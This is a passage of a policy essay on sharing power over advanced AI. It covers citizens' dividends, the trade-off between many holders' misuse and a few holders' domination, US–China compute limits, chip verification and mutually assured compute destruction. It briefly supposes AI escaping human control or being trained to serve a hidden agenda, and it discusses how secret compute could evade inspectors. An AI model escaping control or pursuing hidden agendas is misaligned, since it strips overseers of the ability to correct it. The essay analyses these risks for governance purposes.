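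Sanders cites Norway's fund as a precedent. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes sovereign wealth funds as investing a state's surplus revenues, which is how Norway's began. Norway's fund invests only abroad, and its rules limit its power over any listed company, generally to 10 per cent of the votes. The Sanders fund would have a much larger stake in each company because its purpose is to influence them. Schena warns that such a fund would require many hard choices. The commission would probably have to decide early on whether to slow AI down, which could make the public safer but reduce its dividend.

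OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund for AI in an April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the paper also proposes paying citizens dividends from AI-driven growth. A fund that held a few per cent of each developer could pay such dividends but would have little influence over what the developers did.

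Saunders writes in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that by June, President Trump was exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5 per cent stake, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* In an opinion piece for The Information, Scott Stanford objects that all these plans leave the shares with the government and none explains how a citizen would earn or hold a stake. Sanders's plan does include direct payments, so the objection is unfair to him on income, but Stanford is right that no citizen would own a share or cast a vote.

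### The citizens' dividend

In Plan A, the American government would pay citizens most of the money it raises from permits for chips and robots. Benzinga reports payments of $45,000 for each American adult in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the first payment would cost about $12 trillion, three quarters of what 80 million robot permits would raise at $200,000 each. The later payments depend on the scenario's extraordinary economic growth.

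The United States would also pay an average of $1,200 a year to each of about four billion adults abroad, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China is excluded because it would have its own boom. An American would receive about 37 times as much as a foreigner at first, and about 100 times as much by 2035. Foreigners could not vote against an American government that stopped paying them.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare this dividend with other ways of sharing the proceeds. In their model, production requires both thinking and machines that act on it. Once AI can do all the thinking and anyone with chips can run more copies, chips and robots become the scarce inputs, and nearly all income goes to their owners. The table shows the effects they expect in that case if AI remains under human control.

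| Policy | Inequality of income | Inequality of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in capital for every citizen | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, paid out as a basic income | Lower | Unchanged |
| Permits for chips and robots, paid out as a dividend | Lower | Unchanged |
| Tax on energy, land or consumption, paid out as a basic income | Somewhat lower | Unchanged |
| Tax on the use of AI software, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Unchanged |

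In this model, a tax on AI software could reduce inequality at first, but software's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero. Permits work much like a tax on capital but are harder to evade, because a company has to pay before it builds anything. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's paper also leans towards taxing capital, by shifting taxation from wages to corporate income and capital gains.

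Income and control can be distributed separately. Suppose one person in an economy of ten owns all the machines, which do all the work and produce 1,000 units of income a year. The government could tax 90 per cent of the income and divide the proceeds equally, or divide 90 per cent of the shares in the machines equally.

| | No policy | Dividend | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original owner's income | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
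| Income of each other person | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Original owner's votes | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| Votes of each other person | 0% | 0% | 9% |

The two policies give everyone the same income, but under the dividend the original owner still decides what every machine does. Even a tax of 100 per cent, which would give all ten people 100 units each, would leave that owner in charge. If the owner used the machines to take over the government and stopped paying the dividend, the other nine would have no labour to withhold and no votes in the company.

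The owner could also weaken the dividend legally. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. If income from the machines doubled every year while the dividend grew by 50 per cent a year, the dividend's share of that income would fall from 90 per cent to about 21 per cent after five years.

Citizens who needed money might sell their shares, so Growiec and colleagues argue that citizens should not be able to transfer or accumulate them. Small shareholders also find it hard to act together, and their votes matter only while courts can enforce them. The off-switches that Trammell and Ho describe would not depend on courts, but could let vandals or hackers shut down vital equipment. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the risks would be immense if a government introduced the off-switches badly.

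They also think the fear of relying on payments may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, and show no sign of stopping. This is a good reply to the claim that such payments must collapse. But those countries still depend on human workers, most of whom have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so their record is weaker evidence of what would happen in a country where nobody's work is needed.

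A dividend can also move some power. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that limiting the growth of robots and compute, and paying people the proceeds, "shifts some power around". Someone who receives $1 million a year can buy shares, pay lawyers or support a political campaign. But buying shares gives people control only if existing owners sell voting shares, and political spending helps only while elections and courts still work.

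### The danger of more holders

The strongest objection to spreading AI capability is that it gives more people the means to cause a disaster. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that advanced AI may make it cheap to build weapons that are very expensive or impossible to defend against. An attacker can choose the weakest point or release two pandemics at once, so a defender has to prepare for every kind of attack. Training an AI of a given ability also gets cheaper each year, so a government that lets the technology spread early may be unable to stop the spread later.

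If each of n holders has a probability p of misusing such a weapon in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, the yearly chance is 0.3 per cent for three holders, 3.5 per cent for 36 and 63 per cent for a thousand. Over ten years, the chance for 36 holders is 30 per cent. The difference in risk between small and large groups could be even greater, because a few careful companies or states might each be less likely to misuse a weapon than a typical member of a larger group.

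The essay concludes that the United States and China may have to monopolise the most dangerous AI and stop everyone else from building it. It suggests that this might be tolerable for ordinary people, because machines would produce so much that a few rulers with a mild wish to help others could pay for everyone to live well.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered a leap in hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. In a June review, Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests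 to a weaker model.

The restriction gave defenders about two months' head start, and it let one company decide whose software would be safer. AI Prophecy Index, an anonymous tracker and therefore weak evidence, says that the National Security Agency was using Mythos while CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, had no access. It also mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access through private channels. If those reports are true, Mythos had more holders than Anthropic had chosen.

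### Defences, access and the risk of domination

One reply to the objection is to spread defences before the capability, as Project Glasswing did. If defences stop a fraction d of attempts, the chance that each holder causes a disaster falls from p to p(1 − d). With d at 99 per cent, a thousand holders are about as dangerous as ten with no defences. Software companies can sometimes reach a high d because they can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Kokotajlo proposes the same approach for biological weapons but admits that his answer is less satisfying there, since attack may stay easier than defence.

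He would also let people use powerful models through a company without giving them the weights. A terrorist needs the weights to retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. But Plan A's publication rule weakens this protection. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that someone could apply newly published methods to a model whose weights are already public and make it much more dangerous.

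Keeping the weights from users also leaves control with the company, a point the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* makes about the access that AI companies sell today. The company can train its model to refuse a request or serve a hidden agenda, and in a crisis the company or its government has the real power. Customers who had only access could lose it when they needed it to resist. Providing access without weights is therefore one of the weakest ways to share power, although it is the safest way to share a model. Plan A tries to reduce the problem by having dozens of companies hold their own weights and publish how they trained them.

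A third reply concerns whether misuse by many is a greater danger than domination by a few. A commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that a ruler's mild kindness would not be enough, because many people want to dominate others more than they want to help them. The commenter claims that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and will keep them only if they can still threaten the powerful. The commenter therefore welcomes cheap offensive weapons. This may be right about rifles, but a pandemic would kill the ruler's victims as well as the ruler, and a threat does not deter someone who wants everyone to die.

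The balance between the dangers of misuse and domination depends on how quickly each changes as the number of holders grows. The table assumes that each holder has a one in a thousand chance of misuse each year, and that defences, if there are any, stop 90 per cent of attempts. The chances of domination are invented, but they fall as the number of holders grows because more holders can resist any one of them.

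| Holders | Domination within 10 years | Misuse, no defences | Sum | Misuse, with defences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 31% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 3% | 13% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 3% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 1% | 4% |
| 36 | 1% | 30% | 31% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

On these numbers, a monopoly and a group of 36 holders are equally bad without defences, and the best number is between three and ten. With defences, going from ten holders to 36 adds very little risk. These results assume that misuse and domination are equally bad. If misuse is ten times as bad, the best number is no more than about three without defences, and between three and ten with them.

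Because a government can't take back a published method or a copied model, but can usually extend access later, it has reason to start with a few holders and add more as defences improve. However, the first holders may use that time to become strong enough to refuse to share.

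## Why the strongest would agree, and who would enforce the limit

The actors with the most power can most easily refuse to share it, and they would also lose the most under a limit. A one-third ceiling would take nothing from a state with a tenth of the world's AI chips and would protect it from larger rivals, while a state with 70 per cent would have to give up more than half of its chips.

### A sure third or a gamble on everything

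Suppose the leading state can either sign a treaty that guarantees it a third of the world's power or race for all of it and get nothing if it loses. If having all of it is worth exactly three times as much to the state as having a third, it should race whenever its chance of winning is above one in three, and most leaders would like those odds.

But a third may be enough to keep a country safe and rich, and the other two thirds may add much less. A race could also end in catastrophe for everyone, such as nuclear war or AI that escapes human control. Let v be the value of a guaranteed third, as a fraction of the value of having everything, and let d be the chance of catastrophe. The leader should race only if its chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, is above v/(1 − d).

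| Value of a sure third, compared with everything | Races above this chance of winning, if there is no risk of catastrophe | If the risk is 30% | If the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 48% | 67% |
| 58% | 58% | 82% | Never races |
| 90% | 90% | Never races | Never races |

In the table, a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race, so a leader who thinks it is worse should be more cautious than the table implies. The last column applies to Kokotajlo, who thinks a loss of control is more likely than not under race conditions. The second applies to someone who thinks that risk is negligible, and who can reasonably want to race. Much of the disagreement about whether the leader would sign comes from different estimates of d.

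The treaty also has to last. Suppose the leader has a 50 per cent chance of winning a race today, with no risk of catastrophe, and values a guaranteed one-third share as much as a 58 per cent chance of winning. It should sign a treaty that is certain to hold. But suppose the treaty has an even chance of collapsing after the others have caught up, which would leave the leader with only a 30 per cent chance of winning. Signing is then worth 44 per cent on average, less than the 50 per cent chance the leader has if it races now.

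A leader's own chance of winning can also be lower than their country's. If a country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and its president has an even chance of then coming out ahead of the company heads at home, the president's own chance is only 30 per cent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that presidents and chief executives are the hardest people to persuade, but that even they can't be sure who would end up commanding the AI. Soldiers, employees and ordinary citizens could belong to the winning country and still live under a dictator.

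### Who expects to be ahead

Rivals can fail to sign an agreement because each is too confident of winning. If American leaders think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, Chinese leaders think they have a 50 per cent chance, and each side wants a matching share, their demands add up to 120 per cent, and no agreement can meet both.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn doubts that China will feel it needs a deal. The United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side, but he expects them to change their minds once they see that America's larger stock of chips will keep it ahead. One of Plan A's authors replied to 1a3orn that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That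 is true, but both sides must want a deal at the same time, which is most likely when neither is sure who will lead.

Fear can also lead the leader to negotiate a limit. A rival that expects to lose everything may attack first, because the leader cannot credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later (the commitment problem). The leader can lower that risk by letting the rival keep up.

The leader might also accept a smaller share if the total grew enough. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson gives the division of compute before the deal and the division Plan A would produce by 2040.

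| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

Plan A contains no one-third limit, but the American share of the world's compute would end up close to a third. The world's compute would grow about 10,000-fold over the 2030s, so even with a smaller share, the United States would have more than 4,000 times as much as before. This growth would compensate it for the smaller share only to the extent that compute would have grown more slowly without a deal.

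Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the bargain fails anyway, because the terms that would attract China, such as access to American research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, cites a commentator called Yishan, who similarly thinks China might accept equality but not a treaty that locked in American superiority. Mowshowitz thinks that if this is right, the two countries probably could not agree on any terms, though desperate times could change that.

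Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can add or remove concessions until both sides are content. But he now wishes Plan A had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it, since an offer is more believable from a government that has already made a sacrifice. He thinks the United States would lose little by going first, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow them too.

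### One enforcer

If three states have equal armies, a world police force needs a larger army than any one state has to defeat a single state. To defeat two that resist together, it needs more than both combined, which is over 40 per cent of the world's military power. It would then exceed the one-third limit it was meant to enforce, and nobody could make it comply.

The enforcer could instead borrow its forces from the members. The United Nations Security Council works roughly this way, and each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself. Such a body can restrain weak states but not the strongest ones.

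Plan A has no world regulator. Each government would regulate its own companies and let the others check.

### Rivals watching each other

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes the checks in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would jointly supervise the few companies that design and make AI chips. They would trace existing chips through sales records, move them into licensed data centres and send auditors to each other's sites. Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of the chips.

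Auditors also need to know what the chips are doing, without exposing the owner's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one method. Devices on the network cables record the data that passes through. The operator commits to a fixed set of records before it knows which ones the inspectors will pick. Inspectors then choose some at random and check them in a sealed environment with no outside connection, for example by rerunning the declared model to see whether it gives the same output.

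Inspectors need to re-run only a small share of the records if they choose them at random. If they re-run one record in 100,000, an operator who hides a million forbidden computations among the honest ones has about one chance in 22,000 of escaping detection.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of Plan A's first equipment at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core work as not started or behind schedule, while the scenario has the equipment working worldwide in about three years.

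Some chips would stay hidden. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, gives a median estimate that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. It puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the open ones, or being on course to do so, at around 20 per cent. That is a serious danger for a ban on certain kinds of AI, because one hidden success could defeat it. A share limit is much less vulnerable, because hiding so few chips barely changes a state's share.

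Smuggling could still prevent an agreement. Kokotajlo worries that China may not know where all its smuggled chips are, in which case it could not prove its honesty even if it wanted to. He said that, for an agreement, Beijing's ability to find Chinese chips matters more than Washington's.

### Computing power as a hostage

Inspectors can report that the strongest state has broken the rules, but they can't make it stop. Under Plan A, the other side could destroy that state's data centres.

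The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese troops, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed and one side moved to seize the other's site, the operators would destroy the chips before leaving. The chips would also need a regular coded message from the rival country to keep working. This proposal is called mutually assured compute destruction. It places the sites in remote areas abroad because missiles aimed at a data centre outside Washington could start a world war.

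The clause is there because a party might break the deal and race ahead. Plan A would hold back the most dangerous research but let the number of chips grow, so anyone who broke the deal could move much faster than was possible before it. Davidson cites Plan A's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Compute would grow 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Monthly inspections would therefore be frequent enough at the start, but by 2033 an explosion could begin and end between two inspections.

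Davidson doubts that the other side could detect a breach and destroy the chips in time. The cheating state might disable the shutdown codes, fly in troops to guard its data centres, or copy its new models elsewhere before losing the chips. Enforcement would be harder with more countries involved. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China, the United States would depend on China to destroy them.

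Davidson's greater worry is that nobody would want to enforce the limit. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a state from striking first. Here the same fear would stop a state from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Suppose China would lose 60 per cent of its economy that way, but everything under American domination. China should act only if it thinks domination is more than 60 per cent likely, and it might have a few days to decide. Destroying the data centres might not be enough, since robots and chip factories could quickly replace them. Davidson argues that those would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy.

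Kokotajlo accepts that the loss would be enormous and says it should be, because otherwise governments might threaten each other's data centres over a tariff. He argues that a breach other countries judged too mild to justify the loss would probably be less dangerous than what the world is heading for now. But he also says his team's main concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. If governments can misjudge danger in this way, they could also fail to respond to a dangerous breach.

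1a3orn suggests that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips could also use the weapon to get ahead, by destroying everyone's chips. Nuclear powers can see missiles on radar, but the warning here would be a disagreement among experts. Friedman adds that exposed data centres invite a first strike or a panicked response to a false alarm, unlike nuclear submarines, which can survive an attack and wait.

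The plan could also bring back the concentration of compute that a share limit is meant to prevent. Each side would keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction, in proportion to what it held before the deal. If all the other chips were destroyed, the United States' share of the world's compute would go from 35 per cent back to 80, and its advantage over China would rise from less than two to one to ten to one. This should make the United States more willing to sign, but it also gives China, the weaker party, the least reason to carry out the threat.

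Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but governments would have to trust AI with the decision before settling whether it could be trusted. His other proposal is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly instead. Anyone who broke that deal would first have to build more chips, which takes time. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative, but he prefers to let the number of chips grow because governments can't undo a software advance the way they can destroy a data centre.

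### Who decides what breaks the deal

1a3orn's main complaint is that Plan A explains in detail how each side could ruin the other but says almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns while it works, which American regulators think is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi gives way on condition that the United States bans the same thing.

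Treaties usually offer something better than this, such as a panel that decides trade disputes by agreed rules. 1a3orn suspects that such a procedure is missing here because any that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. If other countries had the deciding vote, both might reject it.

The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. The author argued that even without one, openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, like American and Soviet staff during the Second World War. But those allies had a common enemy, and they fell out soon after the war ended.

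A share limit would need fewer judgements of this kind, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can decide whether a new way of learning is dangerous. But someone would still have to rule on borderline cases, as the standing committee did for European tanks, and decide when a breach was serious enough to punish.

Friedman objects that Plan A depends on each government having the other's strengths. The United States would suddenly have to direct private industry as China does, although Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve treaties. China would have to open itself to independent auditors, although its ruling party has never accepted outside limits on its discretion. He recommends starting with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

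Replies to other critics partly answer this objection. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points out that an American president can already commandeer companies' production under emergency law and use export controls to block a model's release. Kokotajlo notes that the Trump administration went quickly from opposing AI regulation to restricting a Claude model. These examples show that the US government can stop a company abruptly. They are weaker evidence that it could run inspections for ten years under several presidents, and they don't address China's side of the objection.

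Kokotajlo's team has also run about 100 war games. The players representing the United States and China quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late. About ten of the games began with both countries interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one that still went wrong, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi, which would have been allowed under a rule that capped each state at half of the world's military and computing power.

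Plan A estimates that governments have a 5 to 20 per cent chance of adopting its proposal or something like it. Friedman quotes an earlier range of 3 to 15 per cent, along with Plan A's estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The 5 to 20 per cent range and the 48 per cent figure together imply a chance of about 3 to 10 per cent that a deal is both adopted and still sound after ten years. Plan A replies that it is recommending the deal, not predicting it. That is fair, but a leader deciding whether to sign should give a lot of weight to the 48 per cent figure.

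### What governments may lose by waiting

One response to these difficulties is to wait until the danger is clearer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines developments during the wait that could make restraint impossible. The paper concerns limits on training, based on a treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but many of the same developments would weaken a share limit.

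Barnett lists 15 of them and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Better training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Losing track of existing chips; chip production that spreads to more places; a society that depends on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | Company influence; states that refuse inspection |

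A dangerous model is hard to contain because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which is easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

As methods improve, inspectors would also have to track smaller amounts of compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only one in about ten years at the slow rate, or in under three at the fast rate, and no inspector could find every chip. Few trends last that long, but the wide range of estimates shows how little anyone knows about how long inspection would remain workable.

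Barnett recommends preparations that would keep open the option of halting AI, but doesn't ask governments to halt it now. These preparations are tracking chips, building location checks into new ones, keeping chip production in few places, and talking to China. The paper also advises against selling chips to many small buyers, who could rent them in large data centres instead.

That last piece of advice conflicts with the aim of spreading power, because it would leave most chips with a few cloud companies. Governments could avoid the conflict by limiting the number of sites without limiting the number of owners. Thirty companies could each own chips in the same ten inspected sites, provided the operator could not switch off an owner's chips at will.

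Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. People who expect AI to develop slowly will find this unconvincing, because the same argument would justify preparing for almost any danger. Vitalik Buterin, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that the two camps agree in advance on what would change their minds, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an extreme pandemic. Each camp could sign such an agreement because it would expect to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have ignored many earlier red lines.

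### Companies, surveillance and frozen rankings

A government that signed a limit would have to impose it on companies that had grown rich without one. Barnett expects them to lobby hard, perhaps with persuasive AI, and mentions a reported case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Davidson says that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. Some companies would support a share limit, however, because it would bind only the largest companies and benefit their smaller competitors, whereas a pause would cost all of them money.

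Other critics fear the government more than the companies. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that states caused most of the horrors of the past, and that Plan A's checks are meant to catch countries that cheat, not officials who abuse their access. 1a3orn calculates that only about a thousandth of Plan A's compute would come with even a partial promise not to store users' conversations. If people used AI for nearly everything, a government that could read those conversations could monitor almost all of their activity.

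The paper's answer is that the American government can already see into data centres, and that the monitoring would let the public and other countries see in too. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay replies that officials now have to ask a company for records and give a lawful reason. A device on the cable would remove that step. This seems right, and is a good reason to collect no more than a rule requires. Inspectors enforcing a share limit need to know how many chips there are and who controls them, but they don't need to read anyone's conversations.

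Another commenter objects more generally that every plan that spreads power has a similar version in which the people in charge keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that version. For example, the United States and China could agree to inspect each other and drop every protection for everyone else. Buterin's comments suggest a partial safeguard. He distinguishes a button that stops everyone's AI, including its owner's, from one that lets its owner stop other people's AI and keep their own running. The first kind is much less useful to a would-be dictator.

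Limits can also preserve today's ranking of countries, for example if permits let every country grow at the same rate. A one-third ceiling is fairer to latecomers, because a country with 8 per cent could quadruple its share before reaching the limit. But the ceiling helps them only if they can get chips, which export controls may prevent.

An agreement can also lock in who makes the rules. Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly divided countries into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign it, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.
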